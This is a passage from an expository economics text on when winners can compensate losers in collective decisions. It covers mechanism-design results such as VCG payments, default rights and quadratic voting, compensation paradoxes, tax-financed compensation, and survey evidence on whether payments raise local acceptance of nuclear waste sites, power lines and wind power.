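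In this game's equilibrium, neither participant is honest. A winner who would gain g offers 2g/3 + 1/12, and a loser who would lose ℓ demands 2ℓ/3 + 1/4. With a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4, the offer is about 0.48 and the demand about 0.52, so they fail to reach a deal that would have produced a surplus of 0.2.

They could also fix a payment of 1/2 in advance and go ahead only if both accept it. The table compares these schemes with the best choice.

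| Scheme | The project goes ahead when | How often | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | the gain exceeds the loss | 50% | 0.167 |
| Both name a price | the gain exceeds the loss by at least 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 |
| Fixed payment of 1/2 | the gain is above 1/2 and the loss below 1/2 | 25% | 0.125 |

Naming prices blocks almost half of the worthwhile projects, but it still achieves 84 per cent of the possible surplus because the blocked projects are the least valuable ones. The fixed payment achieves 75 per cent, but each person does best by being honest whatever the other does, so nobody has to guess how far the other is misstating their value.

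The three towns could do the same. Town 1 might promise 1.5 to each neighbour if the group chooses A, and the plant would then need all three votes. The result depends on the guess of 1.5, since a neighbour that would lose 2 would vote against. A group has even fewer options if it does not want to decide in advance who pays whom. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023) study choices between the status quo and one alternative, where honesty must be a dominant strategy and participation must be voluntary. They find that unanimity is the only such rule that treats everyone alike and that no other such rule improves on.

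If the group can impose its decision, it can instead give up a little efficiency by ignoring the preferences of one person, the sink. Nath and Sandholm calculate the loss from choosing the best option for everyone else. If everyone's values lie within a range 10 wide, the group can lose up to 10 in total, because it might override the sink's strongest preference. That is 1 per person in a group of ten and 0.1 in a group of a hundred, and no rule of this type has a smaller worst-case loss.

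Picking the sink at random roughly halves the worst expected loss when there are two options. When there are more options than people, it does not improve the worst case. Nath and Sandholm also tested random sinks on people's ratings of films and jokes, with groups of 10 to 210. The average loss was about 5 to almost 100 times smaller than the worst case for two options, and the difference was greatest in the largest groups.

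*A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice* (Faltings, Faratin and Rodriguez, 2005) describes a scheme that also gives up some efficiency to balance the budget. On randomly generated problems, it left participants much better off overall than the VCG mechanism, whose payments leave the group. So when the group has no neutral person, participants can be better off with a slightly worse choice than with payments that leave the group.

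### Many participants

In a larger group, ignoring one person's value does less harm, but voluntary agreement is much harder to reach. Suppose each member's gain from a project is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2. The average gain is 0.5, so in a large group the project is almost certainly worthwhile. But no single report is likely to change the decision, so if payments depended on reports, members would report whatever value brought the highest payment. To keep reports honest, the group would have to pay everyone about the same. Members who lose 1 will agree only if they receive 1, so everyone must receive about 1. Condition (6) gives the same answer, a shortfall of about 1 per person, which is twice the average gain.

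Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that if everyone must agree and their values are independent, then under mild conditions the probability that a group agrees to an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. They also showed that this can happen even when everyone knows the proposal is efficient. Rafael Rob had reached a similar conclusion in 1989 for the settlement of pollution claims.

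Paying for a shared project raises the same difficulty. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of three people. Under the VCG mechanism, each person pays 2, the cost minus the 8 that the project is worth to the other two, so the group raises only 6. With a fourth such person, the project is worth 12 to any three of them, which is more than it costs, so nobody pays anything. Krishna and Perry show that no efficient and voluntary rule collects more on average than VCG payments of this kind, so no such rule can always cover the cost.

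Segal and Whinston note that in ordinary markets, the subsidy per trader shrinks towards zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A seller who asks too much loses the sale to another seller, but a town that exaggerates its loss has no competitor, because the group needs that particular town's consent.

### A better default

The discussion so far has assumed that the loser could stop the project. In 1987, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed that bargaining can be efficient if the parties start with shared rights, for example as partners who each own part of a firm. The equivalent for a collective choice is a default that favours neither side, such as a coin toss.

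Suppose the project goes ahead with probability 1/2 if the winner and the loser fail to agree. Their default payoffs are then g/2 and −ℓ/2. The most reluctant winner has g = 1/2 and the most reluctant loser has ℓ = 1/2, so the smallest differences in (6) are −1/8 for the winner and 3/8 for the loser. These add up to 1/4, which is more than 1/6, so all four properties can hold together.

A simple rule achieves them. The winner reports the gain g, the loser reports the loss ℓ, and the project goes ahead if g exceeds ℓ. The winner pays the loser (g² − ℓ²)/2, or the loser pays the winner if this is negative. With a gain of 0.8 and a loss of 0.4, the project goes ahead and the loser receives 0.24. With a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.6, the loser pays 0.16 to stop it. A loser who exaggerates now risks paying more to stop a project that would have done little harm. Any coin with a probability of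 heads between about 21 and 79 per cent makes efficiency possible, so it need not be fair.

The drawback is that the loser gives up a veto. A loser who already knows what they would lose has no reason to trade the veto for a coin toss, so the group would have to agree on the default before people learn their values, or impose it.

Segal and Whinston examine a default in which the winner may go ahead without permission but must pay fixed damages. Setting the damages at the loser's average loss, here 1/2, minimises the outside money needed for full efficiency, which falls from 1/6 to 1/24 in this example. Without outside money, a modest compromise, with damages close to 0 or 1, leads to a worse result than giving one side an outright right to decide.

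Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, identifies the structures of rights that let groups solve public-good problems efficiently and voluntarily, or with only slight coercion. Majority rule is one practical candidate. Grüner, in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, supposes that if the efficient rule fails, the group votes by majority and splits the cost equally. People who care little about the project may prefer the efficient rule because they might have to pay more after such a vote. This fallback does not always work, but it replaces the assumption that any one person can stop the project for good.

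Combining decisions can have a similar effect. Suppose two neighbours each own a parking space, and each has a private value between 0 and 1 for every space they hold. If they negotiate over both spaces at once, neither knows whether they will end up buying or selling. The left side of (6), measured in gains over the default, is 1/2 and the right side is 1/3, so efficient trade is possible, which it would not be with only one space to trade. The value of two assets together may also differ from the sum of their separate values. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two people who negotiate over two assets, with three private numbers each.

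### When one person's values reveal something about another's

Condition (6) assumes that values are independent, but neighbours often have similar losses. Suppose that towns 2 and 3 each lose either a little or a lot, with a 75 per cent chance that they lose the same. The group can attach a bet to each report of a large loss. The reporting town wins 1 if the other neighbour also reports a large loss, and loses 3 if not. An honest town breaks even on average, but a town that lies expects to lose 2. Town 1 can take the other side of these bets, so the money stays in the group.

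Daske and March (2024), in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, trace this idea to work by Crémer and McLean in the 1980s and note that, with enough correlation, a rule can have all four properties. If the correlation is weak, the bets must be very large. When the chance of matching losses is only 51 per cent, a lie costs 2 on average only if the town stands to win 49 or lose 51. Few towns would accept such a gamble over a loss of 1. The bets also fail if towns 2 and 3 agree to lie together, since each then wins.

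### When people care about one another

Daske and March found another way around the impossibility for independent values. They assume that each person cares to some extent, positively or negatively, about what others receive, and that only that person knows how much.

In one example, each of two people is equally likely to be selfish or altruistic, and an altruist values the other's money half as much as their own. Each reports which they are. If both report being selfish, each pays 1. If both report being altruistic, each receives 1. Otherwise, the one who reports being altruistic pays the other 2.

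A selfish person expects to receive 0.5 by being honest and to lose 0.5 by pretending to be altruistic. An honest altruist loses 0.5 on average, but the other person gains 1.5, which is worth 0.75 to the altruist. Both therefore expect to benefit from playing. When the payments do not balance, a third person covers the difference. This costs the third person nothing on average, and they will do it for a small fee.

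The group can run this game alongside the real decision and raise the stakes until everyone expects to gain enough to take part. Daske and March prove that any group of at least three people can solve any allocation problem this way, with payments that always balance. They also prove that the extra payments cannot work for two people.

The theorem is very general, which is a reason for caution. The payments have nothing to do with the project, and they make everyone willing to take part only because people enjoy the prospect of others receiving money. Daske and March point out that an outsider could use the same game to extract money from the group. If people's concern for others varies only a little, the stakes also have to be very large. Town councils seem unlikely to agree to this, even if it is mathematically possible.

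### When money is not worth the same to everyone

All these results except Daske and March's assume that people care only about their own value plus their own money. Dropping that assumption can also help the parties agree. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that a buyer and a seller with private information can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they would pay. They find this possible at realistic levels of risk aversion, even when each side has a lot of private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result therefore depends on quasi-linear utility as well as on private information.

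## When can money not compensate the losers?

Garratt and Pycia found a case in which departing from quasi-linear utility helps people agree. Other departures make it harder or impossible to compensate the losers, even when the option has the highest total value. The winners may not have enough money, or the same sum may mean much more to one person than to another. A government may have to raise the money through taxes that discourage work, and some people refuse payment altogether.

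### Winners with little money

Town 1 gains 10 million from a plant at A, but that gain may consist of reliable electricity or cleaner air, which it cannot hand to its neighbours. Suppose that participant i holds w_i in money and cannot pay more than that. Let g_i = u_i(b) − u_i(d) be i's gain from option b over the default d. When these are the only two options, balanced payments can make b acceptable exactly when

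the sum of the losses ≤ the sum over the winners of the smaller of g_i and w_i. (7)

Condition (7) is necessary because each loser must receive at least their loss, and the money must come from the winners. Winner i will not pay more than g_i and cannot pay more than w_i. The condition is also sufficient, because when it holds the group can charge every winner the same fraction of the smaller of g_i and w_i, choosing the fraction so that the charges add up to the losses.

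A plant at A causes total losses of 2, and town 1 is the only winner. If town 1 has only 1.5 in money, the right side of (7) is 1.5, and no payments among the towns can make A acceptable, even though A is worth 8 more in total than no plant. If the plant will bring in revenue, town 1 can borrow against it or pay in instalments, but if the benefit is cleaner air, there is no revenue to repay a lender.

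Limited money also weakens promises to pay at options that are not chosen. When a plant at B was available too, town 2's promise to pay 6 there let town 1 get full coverage of A by paying only 2. That promise is not credible if town 2 does not have the 6. If it has only 3, town 1 has to pay 5 at A. In general, town 1 needs at least 8 minus the amount town 2 can credibly promise, up to 6.

Private information adds a further problem. *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents* (2011) points out that standard rules such as the VCG mechanism no longer work when people have budgets. Under that mechanism, town 1 owes 2 for a plant at A. If it has only 1.5, it can either report its gain honestly and be unable to pay, or understate its gain and lose the plant.

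Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, designed a balanced vote for large groups whose members have tight budgets. It works as follows:

1. Each person buys votes for or against every option. Buying a votes costs c × a², where c is a fixed price, so twice as many votes cost four times as much. Votes against an option cost the same as votes for it.
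2. The others share each person's payment equally.
3. The group adds up the net votes V_k for each option and draws the winner at random. Option k wins with probability e^(V_k) divided by the sum of e^(V_j) over all options.

If three options have net votes of 3, 0 and −3, their chances are about 95, 5 and 0.2 per cent.

The squared cost makes people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose someone values the first of two options more than the second by x. They buy votes until the marginal cost, 2ca for a votes, equals the marginal benefit, which is x times the increase in the first option's chance of winning from an extra vote. In a large group that increase is nearly the same for everyone, so each person's votes are proportional to x, and the option with the higher total value gets more net votes.

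When there are more than two options, it matters that people can vote against an option. If they could only vote in favour, they would spend everything on the two expected front-runners. Any two options could then stay in front because everybody expected them to.

Eguia and colleagues prove that under a quadratic vote, as the group grows, the probability of choosing the option with the highest total value approaches 1 in every symmetric equilibrium, while each person's payment approaches zero. They assume that values are independent and that the options have different average values. In their example, 300 people choose among three options. Each person values the options at either (3, 2, 0) or (0, 2, 3), with the two types almost equally likely. The second option has the highest total value when there are 101 to 199 people of each type. The quadratic vote selects it more than 96 per cent of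 the time. It never wins under plurality voting if people vote sincerely, because nobody ranks it first. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) builds on the quadratic vote so that a group can use its members' forecasts as well as their preferences to decide.

The result may fail in small groups, when values are correlated, or when people collude. More importantly for the losers, the vote finds the best option without compensating anyone. Payments and receipts both shrink towards zero, so someone who would lose 1 from the decision still loses about 1. Limited budgets are therefore a bigger obstacle to making the choice acceptable than to choosing well.

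### When the same sum means more to one person than another

The amount a person will pay for an option equals its value to them divided by the value to them of an extra unit of money. If two people care equally about a new park, but an extra pound matters ten times as much to the poorer one, the richer one will pay ten times as much for the park. Eguia and colleagues show that their voting rule still chooses the option for which people will pay the most in total, but if money is worth less to the rich, this may not be the option people value most. For this reason, they do not recommend the rule for elections. A group can use vouchers instead of money, as the Democratic caucus in the Colorado House of Representatives did when it divided $40 million among proposals. Wealth then buys no influence, but vouchers compensate losers poorly because they cannot be spent outside the vote.

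Wealth effects can also keep a group at its default, because people may pay less for something than they would take to give it up. Suppose a winner would pay at most 10 for a project but would need 12 to give it up once it existed. A loser would need 15 to accept the project but could pay only 8 to get rid of it. If the default is no project, the winner will not pay the 15 the loser needs. If the default is the project, the loser cannot pay the 12 the winner needs. The default can therefore determine the decision as well as who pays.

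Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that each of two states can pass the compensation test against the other. Suppose two villages must choose between two farming policies, and each village prefers one sack of grain and one barrel of wine to two sacks of grain or two barrels of wine.

| Policy | Village 1 | Village 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 sacks | 1 barrel |
| Y | 1 sack | 2 barrels |

Moving from X to Y benefits village 2, which can give one barrel to village 1. Village 1 then has a sack and a barrel, which it prefers to the two sacks it had under X. Village 2 has one barrel, as it did under X, so the move passes the test. But moving from Y to X also passes. Village 1 can give one sack to village 2, which prefers a sack and a barrel to two barrels, and village 1 is left with one sack, as it was under Y.

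Scitovsky proposed counting a change as an improvement only if it passes the compensation test and the reverse change fails. Two states can then no longer each rank above the other, but the stricter test can still rank X above Y and Y above Z without ranking X above Z. With quasi-linear utility neither problem arises, because the test ranks states by their total value in money.

Economists usually add up what each winner would pay for a change and subtract what each loser would need to accept it, without checking whether the winners could compensate the losers. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that this sum can be positive even when no compensation is possible. Suppose that Ann always spends three quarters of her income on bread and the rest on wine, and Ben does the reverse. There are 10 loaves and 10 bottles, and a bottle always costs 1. A policy shifts income from Ann to Ben, with these results.

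| | Ann | Ben | Price of a loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.5 loaves, 2.5 bottles | 2.5 loaves, 7.5 bottles | 1 |
| After | 5 loaves, 1 bottle | 5 loaves, 9 bottles | 0.6 |

At the new prices, Ann would need another 2.82 to be as well off as before, and Ben would pay up to 3.20 to keep his gain. Although the sum of his gain and her loss is +0.38, Ben cannot fully compensate Ann and still be better off than before, because the policy creates no bread or wine and the two had already traded until no further exchange could help both. The reverse policy also has a positive sum, of about 0.50.

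The sum misleads because it uses a price that the payment would change. If Ben paid Ann 2.82, she would spend most of it on bread, the price of bread would rise, and 2.82 would no longer be enough to compensate her.

Defenders of adding up valuations reply that the error is small for small policies. If the policy shifts half as much income, the false gain falls from 0.38 to 0.08. Robert Willig made a related argument in 1976 about ordinary consumer's surplus, the area under a demand curve. If a price change costs someone 5 per cent of their income, and their demand rises 0.8 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, the surplus is within about 2 per cent of the exact compensation. But Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up can differ greatly if it has no close substitute. Neighbours of a power plant often lose such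 things, like a view or a quiet street.

Boadway's objection matters less when a group pays its members in money and the payments are too small to affect prices. If the winners would then pay more than the losers need, they can compensate the losers in full. Actual payment also prevents Scitovsky's reversal. Once village 2 has handed over the barrel, neither village is worse off than under X, and returning to X cannot make one village better off without hurting the other.

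### When the money has to come from taxes

Town 1 is a council, so it would have to tax its residents to pay its neighbours. If the tax discourages work, raising 1 might cost the residents 1.30, and the payments of 2 would cost them 2.60. If town 1 valued the plant at only 2.30 more than no plant, A would pass the ordinary compensation test but town 1 would not agree to pay.

The first general results on compensation through public budgets came from the study of international trade. Murray Kemp and Henry Wan proved in 1976 that any group of countries can form a customs union that leaves no country worse off, inside or outside. The members drop the tariffs among themselves and set a common external tariff that keeps their total trade with outsiders the same as before, so outsiders are unaffected. Each member receives or pays a fixed sum so that, at the union's new prices, it can still afford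 what it consumed before.

The union's tariff revenue is enough to cover these payments. At the new prices, firms choose the most valuable output they can produce, which is worth at least as much as their old output. The gap between the cost of the old consumption and the value of the new output is therefore no larger than the tariff revenue.

Within each country, however, the theorem relies on lump-sum payments, which do not depend on anything the recipient does. To set them, a government would have to know how much each person gains or loses. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman showed in 1980 that taxes on goods and wages can replace lump-sum payments when a country opens to trade. Suppose a country produces and consumes 100 loaves and 100 shirts, each at a price of 1, while a shirt abroad costs half a loaf. After trade opens, firms face foreign prices and switch to 140 loaves and 40 shirts.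 The government sets taxes and subsidies so that consumer prices and take-home wages do not change, and every household can work and consume as before. The country buys the 60 missing shirts for 30 loaves and has 10 loaves left over. The government can use this surplus to cut a tax on something everyone buys, which makes everyone better off.

This scheme needs a separate tax rate for each good and each kind of work. It also assumes that workers will move to the growing industries. But if take-home wages do not change, a shirt-maker has little reason to retrain as a baker. Robert Feenstra and Tracy Lewis argued in the 1990s that a government may also need to pay people to switch.

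Tsyvinski and Werquin (2017), in *Generalized Compensation Principle*, asked what a government can do with an ordinary income tax. Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2023), in *Generalized compensation principle*, developed the analysis further. They look for the tax reform that returns everyone to their old level of welfare after a small change in wages, taxing away the gains and covering the losses. They call the wage change *compensable* if the reform does not leave the government's budget in deficit.

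If wages do not respond to the tax reform, the government only has to change each worker's total tax bill by the amount of their after-tax gain or loss from the disruption. In one example, workers who earn $60,000 lose 1 per cent of their wage, or $600. They would have kept $461 of that after tax, so a $461 tax cut compensates them. The reform also changes marginal tax rates, the share of an extra dollar that people pay in tax. This has almost no direct effect on workers' welfare, because they had already chosen the hours that suited them best and a small adjustment makes them little worse off, but it changes how much they work and therefore how much tax they pay. The budget surplus after the reform equals the average change in earnings from the disruption, minus the revenue lost because the new marginal rates discourage work. A disruption can therefore raise both total earnings and tax revenue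 and still leave too little money to compensate the losers.

The reform becomes harder to design if wages respond to how much people work. Suppose only workers earning $60,000 lose, and the government cuts taxes sharply at that income alone. People who earn slightly less then keep much more of each extra dollar, so they work more. This lowers their wages and leaves them worse off, so they need compensation too, and compensating them changes behaviour again. Spreading smaller tax cuts over all incomes below $60,000 solves this problem.

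Schulz and colleagues apply their formula to the spread of industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Existing estimates suggest that one additional robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.76 per cent at the 10th percentile and raised them by 0.06 per cent at the 85th. The compensating reform cuts taxes by $70 for the worker at the 10th percentile, who earns $9,500 a year. It also cuts taxes by $58 for the worker at the 85th percentile, because the reform itself would lower that worker's wage. The government ends with a deficit of $145 per worker, of which $47 would have arisen without any compensation, so the robots' effect on wages was not compensable. But the calculation leaves out the gains to the robots' owners, and taxing those gains might have closed the gap.

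The formula is accurate only for small changes. The reform offsets at least 95 per cent of workers' losses after a 1 per cent fall in wages, but may offset as little as 53 per cent after a 10 per cent fall. An income tax also must treat two people with the same income alike, even if only one of them lives next to the new plant.

### Do people accept the payments?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people readily agree to side payments when only money is at stake, though not always on the terms that theory predicts. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer tested Coase's reasoning in 1982. Two people could earn $14 together if they agreed on a decision and how to share the money. If they did not agree, one person, chosen by a coin toss, could take $12 and leave the other with nothing. Pairs nearly always agreed on the $14 but typically split it equally, so the person with the stronger position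 accepted $5 less than they could have taken alone. In experiments published in 1985, Hoffman and Spitzer let people win the stronger position in a game and told them that they had earned it. Equal splits were then much less common.

In a 2007 paper, Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin studied prisoner's dilemmas in which players could first promise to pay each other for cooperating. The promises were binding, and players could pay only for each other's choices, which ruled out the self-commitment that caused trouble in Jackson and Wilkie's model. Players cooperated roughly half the time, compared with less than a fifth when they could not make promises. They cooperated most often when the two payments were equal and large enough.

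Offering money may reduce support for a choice when the loss is not financial. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for storing nuclear waste. When asked whether they would accept the site, 50.8 per cent said yes. The same people were then asked whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident of the host community a yearly sum, ranging from $2,175 to $6,525, and only 24.6 per cent said yes. When the researchers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) also reports a second survey, of 206 residents, in which acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

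Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the fall as *crowding out*, meaning that payment weakened people's sense of civic duty. This breaks the rule that payoff equals value plus transfer, because a person's value for the option depends on whether they receive money. Suppose each of town 1's two neighbours loses 1 from the plant and a further k in goodwill if they accept any payment. Each then needs 1 + k. If k is more than 4, the two payments total more than the 10 that town 1 gains, so town 1 cannot compensate them.

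The Swiss survey asked each person both questions, so people may have inferred from the second that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, avoided this by asking each of roughly 6,600 Germans only once how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on new power lines in their neighbourhood. They chose at random who heard nothing about money, who heard that each household would receive a yearly payment, and who heard that their community would receive the money and have to spend it on conservation.

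| Yearly payment per household | Paid to the household: in favour | Paid to the community: in favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| €250 | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| €500 | 64.4% | 67.7% |

Household payments of €100 and €250 reduced support by about 5 percentage points, far less than the fall in Wolfenschiessen. The other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. When Simora and colleagues left out city residents, whom new lines are less likely to affect, none of the payments had a statistically significant effect. So the evidence that payments don't increase support is stronger than the evidence that they reduce it.

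Simora and colleagues also asked opponents of the lines for their reasons. Of those who had been offered money, only 10 per cent said it was too little. About 37 per cent took the offer as a sign that the lines would do harm, and 54 per cent did not want to spoil the landscape at any of the prices offered. These answers suggest that some people refuse because the offer makes them expect harm, which independent information about the risks might change, and others because they do not want to trade the landscape for money.

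The form of payment may matter more than the amount. *Zustimmung zum Ausbau der Windenergie und zur finanziellen Beteiligung*, by Sommer, Weickardt and colleagues, reports a survey of about 7,000 Germans on wind power. Yearly payments to municipalities, cheaper electricity and the chance to buy shares in the project were each associated with higher approval, and fixed yearly payments to residents with lower approval. These are correlations, and the randomised power-line survey found no clear benefit from paying communities. In an experiment with 811 Germans, reported in *Can't buy me acceptance?*, cheaper electricity and payments to the municipality or for social purposes increased acceptance of a hypothetical local wind project but did not win over the small group of firm opponents.

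Lindvall (2025) compared support for wind power with and without compensation in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. Compensation tended to increase support modestly among initial opponents. Even a small shift can win a majority vote, but a group that needs everyone's consent also has to persuade its firmest opponents.

All these surveys asked people what they would do. Leipziger Zeitung's *When wind turbines become visible* (2026) describes a study by Melanie Krause and Stegmaier of how Germans actually voted. In recent years, parties that favour renewable energy lost a significant share of the vote in places where wind turbines first came into view, especially in rural areas and where opponents had organised. Local economic benefits and the chance for residents to invest reduced the backlash at least somewhat.
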